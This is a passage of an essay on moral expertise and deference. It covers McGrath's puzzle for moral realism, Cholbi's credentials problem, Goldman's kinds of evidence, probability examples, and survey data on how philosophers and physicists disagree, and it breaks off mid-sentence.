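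If subjectivists are right, what is wrong for you depends on your own values, and you are usually the best judge of those. You would therefore have little reason to ask a stranger whether abortion is wrong, just as you have little reason to ask one whether you enjoy olives.

Most people will want a strong reason to give up the realist's view of slavery. McGrath found a possible one in how people react to moral deference.

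### McGrath's puzzle for moral realists

McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, used the asymmetry to raise a problem for moral realism. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets out her argument roughly as follows:

1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, it should not seem odd to defer to them.
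3. It does seem odd to defer to them.
4. So moral realism is false.

McGrath wanted to show how formidable the puzzle is, not to refute realism. She thought one of the realist's possible answers was more promising than the others.

The first premise rests on the usual realist belief that moral facts are "neither trivial nor completely unknowable", as McGrath put it in a passage quoted in *Moral Testimony* (Fletcher 2016). If a subject is neither so easy that everyone knows the answers nor so hard that nobody does, some people will probably know more than others. The second premise comes from the comparison with subjects such as geography and physics. The third concerns only pure deference.

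The argument is more convincing as a comparison between theories than as a proof, since a sensible practice can seem odd. Hyun reconstructs it as a comparison, in which the oddity is evidence against realism if anti-realists can explain it and realists can't. He finds a second problem for realists in the same facts. Realists often say that their view fits how people think about morals, for example that people argue as though there were right answers. But people who believed in right answers might be expected to ask those likely to know them.

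### Whether anti-realists can explain the oddity

Emotivists explain why moral deference seems odd by arguing that people defer to get true beliefs, so deferring is pointless if moral judgements can't be true. Hyun objects that deference would then be equally pointless when Cynthia believes her father, or when a drunk man asks the designated driver whether he ought to apologise for an offensive joke, yet neither case seems odd.

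The objection is good but not decisive, because an emotivist could say that Cynthia's father is training her feelings, and that the driver is telling the drunk man how he will feel about the joke in the morning.

Subjectivists say that moral deference seems odd because it means deferring about one's own attitudes. Hyun replies with a variation on the usual example. You overhear Jake say that it is wrong to eat meat, and you ask Jill whether what he said is true. For a simple subjectivist, Jake was talking about his own attitudes, and asking one person about another's attitudes isn't odd. Yet it still seems odd to settle the question by taking Jill's word.

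Relativists who think that moral truth depends on a culture's code are in a worse position, because other people can easily know a culture's code better than you do. Hyun uses an example about fashion against constructivists, and it seems to count against these relativists too. He asks his wife whether a brown jacket would look unfashionable with the rest of his clothes, and believes her answer. Nobody finds his deference odd, even though everyone takes facts about fashion to depend on people's attitudes.

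Error theory makes all moral judgement pointless, not just deference. In the article *Moral Testimony* (not Fletcher's chapter), Hills points out that if there were no moral truth or justified moral belief, the right response would surely be to make no moral judgements at all. But people who dislike moral deference usually think the student who slept through Singer's lecture should have worked out an answer for himself.

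McGrath now thinks that even if anti-realism were true, it could not explain why people find moral deference odd. The explanation depends on how people think about morals, and she told Pierson and Gibert that ordinary people don't think like emotivists. Baseball fans find it strange to defer to others about cheering because they already know that cheering isn't a way of stating facts. But people who campaign to ban abortion believe they are right about something. They would be surprised to learn that emotivism was true, so its truth can't be why they find moral deference odd.

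Hyun makes a similar point with a dilemma. If everyone who finds moral deference odd is an anti-realist, a realist can explain their reaction by their mistaken beliefs. If some of them are not anti-realists, anti-realism doesn't explain why those people find it odd, even if it is true. Similarly, the fact that milk is sour doesn't explain why you don't want to drink it if you haven't noticed that it is sour.

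An anti-realist might answer that people can respond to something they can't put into words, as they do when a sentence sounds ungrammatical. That is possible, but the same people argue about morals as though there were moral facts. The anti-realist would have to explain why people sense that there are no such facts when they react to moral deference but not when they argue.

### Anti-realists with the same puzzle

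Many modern anti-realists try to make sense of moral argument, and this weakens their explanation of why moral deference seems odd. Sliwa grants that emotivism explains the oddity easily, but thinks emotivism implausible because it can't account for moral disagreement. Expressivists such as Allan Gibbard try to account for it. Gibbard thinks that moral judgements express the acceptance of norms, and that another person's finding a norm credible can count in favour of accepting it. This leaves him with no easy explanation of why deferring to that person should seem odd.

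Davia and Palmira make the same point about constructivists. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who acts is committed to Kant's principle, so breaking it is wrong for everyone. David Velleman thinks that everyone who acts is trying to understand themselves, and that this gives different moral outlooks some common themes. On both views, at least some moral questions have answers that don't vary from person to person, so there is something for an expert to know. According to Blanchard, David Enoch has argued more generally that the puzzle can arise for any theory on which some moral judgements are in some way better than others.

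### Deferring to an equal

Davia and Palmira accept that pure moral deference seems odd, but they offer an explanation that many realists can use. It relies on the idea of an epistemic peer, someone as well placed as you are to answer a particular question. Following Thomas Kelly, they define peers as people who are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equally intelligent, thoughtful and unbiased. In a case of pure deference, both people know the same non-moral facts and neither is biased or impaired. They therefore look like peers, and it is odd to defer completely to a peer on any subject.

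Philosophers disagree about what you should do when a peer disagrees with you. Some think you may keep your opinion, some think you should suspend judgement, and some think you should move about halfway towards your peer's opinion. Suppose a husband is 20 per cent confident that eating meat is wrong and his wife is 80 per cent confident. Moving halfway would take him to 50 per cent. Complete deference would take him to 80, which none of these philosophers would recommend.

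Davia and Palmira claim only that the cases which make moral deference look odd don't involve a moral expert. They don't claim that moral experts don't exist, or that all adults are peers on moral questions.

The weak point in this argument is the inference that people who know the same facts are moral peers. If moral judgement is partly a skill, as Sliwa thinks, a husband and wife can agree on every fact about factory farming and one can still be a better judge of whether it is wrong.

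Davia and Palmira argue that critics who use the puzzle against realism can't say that the wife is more familiar with special moral facts, because that would concede that moral facts exist. This is a neat reply, but it doesn't show that the couple are peers. Davia and Palmira accept that their solution works most directly for realists who think moral facts are nothing over and above non-moral ones, and for constructivists like Korsgaard. Realists who believe in irreducible moral facts would also need a theory of how people come to know them.

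The explanation works better as an account of what people assume. Most of us probably assume that another adult who knows the same facts is about as good a moral judge as we are. If so, we will find it odd when someone defers to another person's moral judgement, even if the other person really is a better judge.

### Unreliable or wrong

In a 2018 reply in *Philosophical Studies*, Blanchard argued that the puzzle depends on an ambiguity in the word "inappropriate". A way of forming beliefs can be inappropriate because it is a bad way to find out the truth, or because it is morally wrong. Watching someone constantly is an excellent way to learn what they do all day, but it is usually wrong because it invades their privacy.

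In Blanchard's example, an Orthodox Jew named Eleazar asks his reliable friend Esther whether two foods have the same status under Jewish dietary law. She tells him both are kosher, and he believes her. That seems fine, but it seems much worse for a man to ask Esther whether men and women have equal moral status and believe that they do because she says so.

Realism is a theory about what moral facts are like and how people can know them, so Blanchard argues that it predicts only that asking a reliable person is a good way to learn moral truths. If the second case bothers us because it shows a moral failing, such as not caring enough to think about women's equality, that is consistent with realism. The argument against realism works only if deference is a bad way to learn the truth. Blanchard thinks this very implausible, because if Esther is reliable, her answer is likely to be true whether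 the question is about food or women. Blanchard also quotes Julia Driver's remark that philosophers have reached a consensus that testimony can pass on moral knowledge.

The distinction is useful, and it seems right about this example. As with Sam and his suit, part of what looks bad is that the man has to ask. But Blanchard assumes too quickly that people can find out who is reliable. If they can't, deferring would be a bad way to learn moral truths, even though the truths exist and somebody knows them. This would not count against realism either, since a subject could be real even if nobody could identify the experts on it.

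### What a verdict on realism would settle

If moral realism were false, whether anyone had special authority on morals would depend on which view replaced it. Emotivism and error theory rule out strong moral experts, but Korsgaard's kind of constructivism doesn't. A cultural relativist could regard the elders who know a society's code best as experts on what is right in that society. Even a subjectivist might have an old friend who understands her values better than she does.

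Weak experts could exist even if any of these views were true. An error theorist can agree that Singer knows better than most people what utilitarianism implies about charity, just as an atheist can agree that a theologian knows what Aquinas taught about the soul.

Proving moral realism would not show that there are moral experts, either. Reid believed in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, but he thought nearly everyone could see them, so he would have rejected the first premise of McGrath's puzzle. Davia and Palmira consider another objection to that premise, that disputed questions are borderline cases. On this view, there may be a precise point at which abortion becomes wrong, but nobody can tell where it is. They reply that not all moral questions can be like this, because torturing babies for fun is not a borderline case. That is right, but people may not need experts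 for easy questions like that one, and there may still be no experts on the hard ones.

If realism is true, one person can be closer to the truth than another about a hard question such as what the rich owe the poor, but a realist may have no idea who that person is.

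## Whether a layperson can tell who the experts are

In 2007 Cholbi argued that even if moral experts exist, the people who need their advice have no way of finding out who they are. He called this the credentials problem and thought it insurmountable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who needs a moral expert's advice is not a moral expert.
2. To find out whether an adviser is a moral expert, one has to find out whether her answers to difficult moral questions are correct.
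3. Only a moral expert can find that out.
4. So people who need a moral expert can't tell who is one, and people who can tell don't need one.

The problem goes back to Plato. In the *Charmides*, Socrates argues that testing a doctor means examining what he says and does about health and disease, which only another doctor can do. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates warns Hippocrates, a young man eager to become Protagoras' pupil, that buying teaching is riskier than buying food. A shopper can take food home and ask someone who knows about diet before eating it, but a pupil takes the teaching into his soul as he hears it and has already become better or worse by the time he leaves.

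Applied to doctors, this argument fails at step 3, which is false in medicine. Patients can sometimes tell good doctors from bad ones because they can tell whether they have recovered. Cholbi therefore needs a reason to think step 3 is true in ethics.

Laypeople can judge some moral answers for themselves. Anyone can rule out an adviser who sees nothing wrong with torturing babies, but that doesn't single out the experts, because nearly everybody passes this test. People can also recognise a good answer that they could not have found, as they do with riddles. Julia Driver has suggested that we identify moral experts as we identify good art critics, by how convincing we find their explanations. A listener who understands an explanation doesn't need to defer on that question, but she might reasonably trust the same adviser on the next one, although a person can also explain a mistaken view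 very convincingly.

### Arguments, colleagues, diplomas and motives

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might help a layperson choose between two experts who disagree. She can consider the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what qualified people think of them (which includes their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A physicist's argument consists largely of claims that only specialists can assess, but a layperson may still learn something from a debate. Suppose Ann answers every piece of evidence that Bob puts forward, and Bob never answers hers. The listener can't tell whether Ann's answers are correct, but Goldman thinks the listener can cautiously take them as a sign that Ann knows more. He puts less weight on how quickly and smoothly Ann replies, since a well-coached witness can also reply that way.

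A listener can follow much more of an ethicist's argument than a physicist's, since thinking about an example like Singer's pond doesn't require calculus. But if she follows the argument and finds it convincing, she isn't deferring to the ethicist. If she only watches who wins the debate, she is observing a skill that philosophers practise constantly and can use to defend a false conclusion. Winning debates is therefore decent evidence of weak expertise, in Mintz-Woo's sense, but poor evidence of strong expertise.

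Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks if they are copying one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word, however many of them there are and however reliable he is. Goldman uses probability theory to show that a second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. If she would agree with him 80 per cent of the time in either case, her agreement adds nothing. It does add evidence if she ran her own experiment or checked his reasons for flaws he had missed.

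Physicists do both of these things. Ethicists search one another's arguments for flaws, but they can't have a second laboratory repeat an experiment, and colleagues who studied the same books may share the same blind spots. They also disagree about a lot. McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that if moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree, we might think we could tell who the experts were. Whether we could would depend on how they had come to agree, since a profession trained by a few like-minded professors could all agree and still be wrong.

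Laypeople can misjudge scientific agreement too. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a layperson shouldn't trust the creationists more. But he assumes that this layperson knows roughly how each group forms its beliefs, and someone who grew up among creationists may not.

The value of a credential depends on the expertise of the people who award it. Goldman thinks a layperson who can verify that some physicists are experts can plausibly infer that the students they train and the colleagues they vouch for are experts too. A physics degree is good evidence of expertise because it can be traced back to verified successes. Without such successes, a profession can award many diplomas without having much expertise. Goldman's example is the mental health profession, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes described it in 1994.

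An ethics degree shows that examiners found a student knowledgeable about moral theories and good at arguing. These are among Singer's marks of a moral expert, but McGrath objected, in her conversation with Pierson and Gibert, that any undergraduate who had paid attention in an introductory course would meet his standard. She also pointed out that two professors with PhDs and neighbouring offices may disagree about everything. The hospital ethicist's certificate and the Shia rules for finding the most learned jurist are similarly limited, since both rely on insiders to vouch for insiders.

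Evidence of bias carries over to ethics better than the other kinds. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A layperson who knows nothing about cancer can use that information. She can also discount an ethicist who takes a drug company's money and defends its prices. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. Gibert suggested to McGrath that philosophers may have one, because they advance their careers by finding new objections, even to widely accepted views, and so their incentive isn't simply to find the truth. Physicists also like to overturn accepted views, but an experiment can show that they are wrong.

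Even a perfectly disinterested adviser may have poor judgement, so this evidence is mostly useful for deciding whom not to trust.

### The eclipse

Goldman thought a track record might be the layperson's best evidence of who the experts are. But a layperson who can't answer questions in astronomy seems unable to tell who has answered them correctly in the past.

His solution is that anybody may later be able to answer a question that only specialists can answer today. Suppose an astronomer in the year 2000 says there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can check by looking at the sky. If such predictions keep coming true, people can conclude that astronomers have some special way of knowing, without learning what it is.

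Luck is a poor explanation of many such successes. Goldman points out that the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to choose from indefinitely many possible series of steps. Car repair is a smaller example, since a driver who couldn't have said what was wrong with the car can tell that it now starts.

Track records have limits even in science. A juror usually can't look up how often an expert witness has been right. Success on one kind of question is also only weak evidence of reliability on a very different kind, so accurate predictions of eclipses give a layperson little reason to believe a physicist who says that space has extra dimensions.

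People will never be able to observe whether it is wrong to eat pigs, so those who want to test an ethicist have to compare her answers with what they already think.

### Ten right answers and ten agreements

Invented figures can illustrate how much a layperson loses by having to work out who the experts are. Suppose that in some field experts are right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and ordinary people on 60 per cent. Ruth, an ordinary person, meets an adviser who she thinks is equally likely to be an expert or another ordinary person, so she starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the adviser is an expert.

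If Ruth can check the adviser's answers, as people can with eclipses, the calculation is short:

- An expert gets a given question right with probability 0.9, and an ordinary person with probability 0.6.
- Each right answer therefore multiplies the odds that the adviser is an expert by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.
- Ten right answers out of ten multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times over, which gives about 58 to 1.

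Now suppose Ruth can't check anything and knows only whether the adviser agrees with her. Assume that their errors are independent, so the adviser is no more likely to be wrong on the questions Ruth gets wrong than on the others. On a yes-or-no question, they agree if they are both right or both wrong.

- An expert agrees with Ruth with probability (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.58.
- An ordinary person agrees with her with probability (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52.
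- Each agreement multiplies the odds by 0.58 / 0.52, or about 1.115.
- Ten agreements out of ten give odds of about 3 to 1.

Three to one is some evidence, so Cholbi's conclusion is too strong if Ruth's own opinions are better than chance. But she will rarely get even this much. Over a hundred questions, an expert would disagree with her on about 42 and an ordinary person on about 48, and she would have to know them for a long time to notice the difference. Whenever the expert corrected one of her mistakes, it would seem to Ruth that the expert was wrong.

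Real people's errors are also not independent, because neighbours tend to share prejudices. Suppose that whenever Ruth is wrong, an ordinary adviser from her town has an 80 per cent chance of being wrong too. Ruth gets 40 out of a hundred questions wrong, and the adviser makes the same mistake on 32 of them. The adviser still gets 40 wrong, so the other 8 mistakes fall among the 60 questions Ruth gets right, which leaves 52 that both get right. They agree on 32 + 52 = 84 questions.

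An expert whose errors are independent of Ruth's agrees with her on only 58 questions in 100, while a neighbour who shares many of her mistakes agrees on 84. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the adviser is an expert by 0.58 / 0.84, or about 0.69, and ten agreements leave odds of about 41 to 1 against it. A neighbour whose errors are independent of Ruth's makes 40 per cent of her mistakes, and agreement starts to count against expertise once neighbours make more than 47.5 per cent of them.

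Agreement with Ruth also counts against an adviser if she is wrong more often than she is right, even when their errors are independent. Pierson and Gibert explained in their conversation with McGrath that someone with unreliable moral judgement will therefore pick out other unreliable people as experts, because those are the people who agree with her. Someone with a terrible sense of direction doesn't have this problem, since she can see who gets lost.

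### Whether the advice makes lives go better

Amber Riaz argued in 2021 that ethics has an independent check on expertise. She calls it feedback, meaning good or bad changes in people's lives after they start following someone's advice, when nothing else important has changed. If someone's advice turns out well in a high proportion of cases, Riaz thinks the best explanation is that the adviser has moral knowledge. She has in mind a fairly traditional, close-knit community, where people know each other's business, and she doubts that anyone could advise everyone about everything.

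Suppose two brothers in a village haven't spoken since one of them kept all of their father's land. An older neighbour tells them what she thinks each owes the other, and they follow her advice. A year later their families are eating together again. If she has helped a dozen other families in the same way, people have some reason to bring her their own quarrels.

Riaz accepts that someone has to use moral reasoning to judge that the brothers are better off, but she thinks this reasoning is too elementary to make the adviser redundant. This is a good answer to Cholbi, because anyone in the village can see that the feud was bad and has ended, although neither brother could have worked out a fair division of the land.

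However, good advice doesn't always make life better for the person who takes it. Riaz herself notes that what is morally good often differs from what is good for the person concerned. An employee who reports her company's fraud may do the right thing and lose her job and most of her friends. A wife who takes advice to put up with a bullying husband may get a quieter home. Advice may also affect other people. A planter who followed his neighbours' advice about managing slaves might have prospered and praised the advice. Observers could count the effects on the slaves too, but they would first need to know that slaves matter as much as planters.

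Riaz's test seems to work best for disputes in which everyone affected can complain and people broadly agree on what a good outcome would be. It helps less with eating meat or abortion, where the disagreement is largely about whose interests count.

McGrath suggested to Pierson and Gibert that whole societies may get feedback too. Many people think things go worse for a society that adopts immoral policies, and unrest is some evidence of injustice. But the evidence needs interpreting. In 1957 an angry white crowd gathered in Little Rock, Arkansas, because nine black students were due to start at a high school there. The unrest was connected with an injustice, but someone who blamed the decision to admit the students would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

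If moral feedback is scarce, moral experts may be scarce as well as hard to find. In *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, Schmittat and Burgmer (2020) observe that, on standard accounts of expertise, people need feedback to adjust what they do, and conclude that moral expertise is unlikely to develop to a high standard without it. This is a more serious worry than Cholbi's, since Cholbi allowed that there might be experts nobody could identify.

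### Consistency, impartiality and preparation

A layperson can also look for inconsistency. If an adviser says that lying is always wrong and later says that it is fine to lie to a dying aunt, logic alone shows that at least one of these statements is false. But most inconsistencies in ethics are less obvious. For example, people disagree about whether it is inconsistent to save a child drowning in a pond but ignore a child in need abroad. An adviser can also be consistent but wrong, like a slaveholder who applied the same principles to every case.

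Impartiality seems a more promising sign, since people often judge badly when they have something to gain. But to use it, a layperson has to know what counts as bias. If a mother says she should spend more on her own daughter than on a stranger's, partiality might be distorting her judgement, or she might be right about what parents owe their children. Singer's followers and his critics would disagree about which is true.

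Lohmar's argument about future selves suggests a way to look for experts without checking their answers. If a person judges better after preparing carefully, she can look for people who have prepared more than she has. Lohmar argues that her improvement is more than a feeling, because she expects it beforehand, can often say afterwards exactly what she had overlooked, and would say the same of another person who prepared carefully. He admits that these viewpoints aren't fully independent. His method gives a layperson some reason to prefer a careful adviser to a careless one, but it can't help her choose between two careful advisers who disagree.

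### People who were right early

McGrath has proposed a personal kind of track record. Suppose that when you and a friend have disagreed about moral questions, you have usually come to accept her view after more thought or experience. If this has happened often enough, it may be reasonable to think she is more likely than you to be right about whatever you disagree on now.

This improves on simple agreement because you judge the person later, when you are better informed. In Ruth's case, if her considered opinions were right 80 per cent of the time and errors were still independent, an expert would agree with them 74 per cent of the time and an ordinary person 56 per cent. Ten agreements would then give odds of about 16 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 before. But the reason you changed your mind matters. If you came to agree with your friend after having children of your own, that is some confirmation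 of what she said, but if she kept talking until you gave in, your agreement is more like that of the guru's disciples.

Historical figures have records of this kind on a larger scale. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, argued in the 1780s that animal suffering matters morally. John Stuart Mill, another utilitarian, proposed in the British Parliament in 1867 that women be given the vote. In their interview with McGrath, Pierson and Gibert noted that utilitarians cite such cases, along with prison reform, the abolition of slavery and gay rights, as evidence for their view. They asked whether this record also gives some support to present-day utilitarians who want people to give future generations more weight. McGrath said that, to be fair to them, she thought she would have to say yes.

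This point has some merit. People today are far more than 60 per cent sure that slavery was wrong, so early opposition to slavery is closer to a confirmed success than to mere agreement. As with the eclipse, a claim that once divided people is now obvious to nearly everyone.

But an astronomer's prediction doesn't cause an eclipse, whereas moral reformers help to create the opinions by which later generations judge them. We agree with Mill about women partly because he influenced us. This doesn't cast doubt on the wrongness of slavery, because we have much better reasons to believe that slavery was wrong, beginning with what enslaved people said about their lives. But on less clear-cut questions, we may be crediting reformers with insight because their side won.

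A fair record of the utilitarians also has to include their failures. Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it was meant to improve them. McGrath said one would have to compare the utilitarians' record with that of Kantians and virtue ethicists. The Quakers, whose outlook was very different, would do well in such a comparison. And someone who rejected every custom of the time would have opposed slavery early, along with customs worth keeping.

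Historical records are also hard to apply to the living. Opposing slavery doesn't set any present-day adviser apart, since nearly everyone opposes it. A layperson who wants to use Bentham's record has to extend her trust in him to his intellectual heirs, as people extend trust in proven physicists to their students. She can't easily identify the next Bentham by character or method either. McGrath contrasted Bentham's abstract reasoning about animals with the change in American attitudes to same-sex couples in the 1990s, which she attributed largely to well-liked public figures coming out as gay. She added that reformers face a special obstacle because when a wrong is common, many otherwise decent people commit it, and their decency looks like evidence that it isn't wrong.

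### How much of one's own judgement goes into the check

All these tests require the layperson to use some moral judgement of her own. She has to decide whether the brothers are better off, whether a mother's partiality is a bias, and whether Bentham was right about animals. Critics conclude that none of the tests is independent of that judgement.

A layperson can sometimes test a moral adviser even though she relies on her own moral judgement. Someone who watches for an eclipse to check an astronomer's prediction relies on her own eyesight, and the check works because seeing that the sky has gone dark is much easier than predicting it and doesn't depend on any theory of astronomy. A moral test can work the same way when a layperson uses an easy judgement, such as that a feud is bad, to help test someone who makes difficult ones. This doesn't work when the layperson's judgement is as disputed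 as the adviser's answer, and, as Cholbi observed, people mostly want expert help with disputed questions.

Sliwa has another reason for rejecting the demand for an independent check. If nobody can trust an adviser without one, she argues, nobody can assess the reliability of her own moral judgement either. McGrath's earlier work seems to accept something like that consequence. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) challenges McGrath's arguments, which imply that he isn't entitled to regard his own judgement about controversial moral questions as more credible than other people's. So a layperson who can't identify moral experts shouldn't be too confident in her own moral opinions, because she has no better evidence of her own reliability than of anybody else's.

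McGrath thinks the main difference from physics is that moral experts are harder to identify. According to Phillips's (2020) review of her book *Moral Knowledge*, her working hypothesis is that people can gain moral knowledge in any of the ways they gain ordinary empirical knowledge, and can fail to gain it for the same reasons. One of those ways is taking someone's word, and she told Pierson and Gibert that people can acquire knowledge by deferring on morals just as they can by deferring on science. But they usually lack good evidence about whom to believe on moral questions. McGrath called this a deep problem, but one of degree, since people get some feedback about moral questions and might get more in other circumstances.

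Her view fits the suggestion in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* that moral deference looks odd because the adviser seems no better placed than the person who defers. If Ruth cannot tell that her adviser is an expert, it is natural for her to treat the adviser as an equal.

If deferring to moral experts looks odd because there are no independent checks on them, then deference should look odd wherever such checks are missing, even when nothing moral is at stake. That seems to be true of philosophical questions such as whether people have free will. Someone who believed in free will only because a professor had said so would look almost as foolish as the student who slept through Singer's lecture, even if the professor had studied the question for thirty years.

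## What disagreement among moral philosophers shows, compared with disagreement among physicists

Philosophers disagree about free will and about morals, so someone who wanted to take a professor's word on either would first have to choose a professor. When two specialists give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong. But physicists also disagree, so disagreement alone can't show that a field has no experts. It matters how widely the specialists disagree, and about which questions.

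### What philosophers think

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the second of the two large PhilPapers surveys of the profession. In the autumn of 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to take it, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. The table gives the percentage who accepted each answer or leaned towards it. In the last two questions, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people.

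| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is moral realism true? | Yes 62, no 26, other 12 |
| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37, deontology 32, consequentialism 31, other 18 |
| Is it permissible to eat animals? | Yes 48, only products such as milk 27, neither 18, other 10 |
| Is abortion permissible in the first trimester? | Yes 82, no 13, other 5 |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75, yes 18, other 7 |
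| Should you divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person? | Yes 63, no 13, other 23 |
| Should you push a man off a footbridge to stop it? | No 56, yes 22, other 22 |

The figures for moral theories add up to more than 100 per cent because respondents could choose more than one theory. Virtue ethics alone was chosen by 25 per cent, consequentialism alone by 21 per cent and deontology alone by 20 per cent.

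The respondents were volunteers, and most didn't specialise in ethics. When Bourget and Chalmers adjusted the results to match the profession's mix of genders and specialisms, few changed by more than three percentage points. Specialists in normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong, were only slightly more likely than respondents overall to oppose eating meat (49 per cent against 45).

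Philosophers lean heavily one way on abortion and capital punishment but divide fairly evenly over moral theory. The National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010) develops an argument from Nietzsche that depends largely on the division over theory. It notes that in two thousand years philosophers have reached no rational consensus on any substantive claim about the foundations of morality.

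### What physicists disagree about

Physicists also disagree about the foundations of their field. In 2025, a century after quantum mechanics was developed, the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers to ask what they thought the theory meant. It received more than 1,100 replies, mainly from physicists. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports the results.

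Physicists describe a particle with a wavefunction, a mathematical expression they use to calculate how likely each measurement result is. In the survey, 36 per cent of respondents thought the wavefunction represents something real, 47 per cent thought it is just a useful tool, and 8 per cent thought it describes someone's beliefs about what an experiment will show.

The Copenhagen interpretation, which says that a particle's properties are not fixed until somebody measures them, was the most popular, with 36 per cent of respondents. Another 17 per cent thought that quantum mechanics describes only our information about the world, and 15 per cent favoured the many-worlds interpretation, which says that every possible outcome happens in some universe. Only 24 per cent thought their favourite interpretation was correct. The others considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

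These figures look much like the ones for moral theories. But physicists who disagree about the wavefunction still do the same calculations, and the interpretations broadly predict the same results, so a company can make computer chips without knowing whether the many-worlds interpretation is true.

Disagreement about theory affects practical advice more in ethics than in physics. For example, consequentialists have a reason to push the man off the footbridge that most deontologists would reject. *Bioethicists Today* (2024), a survey of 824 American bioethicists, found that their general moral commitments predict their views on practical bioethical issues. But the connection can't be very strong, since philosophers who disagree about theory mostly agree about abortion and capital punishment.

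### A settled core and a disputed frontier

Physicists no longer argue about the core of their field, such as the mass of the electron, but they still argue about questions at its frontier, such as the nature of dark matter. Laypeople who trust physicists are mostly relying on the core.

Ethics seems to have a core of agreement too. A web page called *ethics data* presents two surveys whose participants were mostly ethicists. The smaller had 48 participants from a random sample of American universities and colleges. All of them thought it wrong to keep slaves, to make children do dangerous work, and to imprison or kill people for their religious beliefs. More than 97 per cent also condemned foot-binding and the use of torture as a punishment.

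Educated people once defended several of these practices, so the agreement has some value. But most people today would condemn them without consulting an ethicist, whereas laypeople know the mass of the electron only because physicists measured it. Agreement on the core of ethics therefore gives a layperson little reason to think that ethicists know things she doesn't.

Ethicists would be more useful on questions where they agree with one another but the public disagrees. Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, notes that most Americans consider the death penalty morally acceptable, while three-quarters of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey do not. If the philosophers agree because they have studied the arguments, those Americans have some reason to reconsider.

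Politics might explain the agreement instead. In both surveys of ethicists, liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one. In the larger survey, 91 per cent of the participants who took a side thought abortion should generally be legal in the first trimester, but only 11 per cent of the conservatives did. But conservatives agreed with the majority on some questions. For example, 80 per cent of them supported background checks for all gun sales. Studying ethics may make people more liberal, or liberals may be more likely to study ethics. Politics doesn't explain why physicists agree on the mass of the electron, because liberal and conservative physicists get the same measurements.

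Physicists also build on one another's settled results, as the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example did. Philosophers now specialise much as scientists do, but Lewis Ross, whose paper LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) announces, describes them as notoriously sceptical about deferring to each other's publications. They can assess the arguments themselves, which may be harder for a layperson. Still, it is awkward to ask the public for a kind of trust that philosophers rarely give each other.

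### The arithmetic of a divided field

Suppose the specialists in a field split 40, 35 and 25 per cent between three incompatible answers to a question. A layperson picks one specialist at random and believes that specialist's answer.

- If the largest group is right, she has a 40 per cent chance of getting the right answer.
- If the second group is right, she has a 35 per cent chance.
- If the smallest group is right, she has a 25 per cent chance.
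- If all three groups are wrong, she has no chance.

If specialists disagree about a question and the most popular answer has 40 per cent support, someone who trusts a specialist picked at random has at most a 40 per cent chance of getting the right answer, however clever or well trained the specialists are. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, at most 25 per cent of respondents accepted any one of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics and rejected the other two, so if only one of these theories is right, no more than 25 per cent accepted it alone. On capital punishment, 75 per cent of respondents are right if it is impermissible, but only 18 per cent are if it is permissible. The limit applies to one question at a time, so a philosopher with the wrong theory may still be right about slavery.

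The layperson might do better to side with the largest group. Suppose 1,000 specialists choose independently among three answers, each with a 40 per cent chance of choosing the right one and a 30 per cent chance of choosing each wrong one. If they divide 400, 350 and 250, the largest group has 50 more members than the second. Each extra member multiplies the odds in its favour by 40/30, so the odds that the largest group, rather than the second, is right are (4/3)⁵⁰ to 1, or more than a million to one.

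That calculation depends almost entirely on the opinions being independent, and philosophers learn from the same books and often from the same teachers. If the thousand opinions carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, split 8, 7 and 5, the odds would fall to 4 to 3. A head count can also mislead if most of the people in it haven't studied the question closely. In *Nature*'s survey, the Copenhagen interpretation was the overall favourite, but only 20 per cent of those who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum physics chose it.

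Archard and others who debated whether philosophers are moral experts gave little weight to disagreement, and Ben Cross thought they had dismissed it too quickly. In 2016 he argued that when moral philosophers with similar credentials disagree about a practical question, other people have no good reason to defer to them. This seems right about eating meat, on which philosophers are nearly evenly divided. It is less convincing about capital punishment, where the size of the majority is at least some evidence. Even if Cross is right, one side may consist of real experts whom outsiders can't identify.

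### McGrath's argument against controversial moral knowledge

In a 2008 essay, McGrath argued that disagreement threatens everybody's moral knowledge, not just the authority of philosophers. As Cosker-Rowland explains, McGrath began with an everyday case in which you think a train leaves at a quarter past the hour and your friend Alice thinks it leaves at half past. If you have no more reason to suspect Alice of a mistake than to suspect yourself, you don't know when the train leaves, even if you happen to be right.

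McGrath applied the same reasoning to questions such as abortion, the death penalty and how much to give to the poor:

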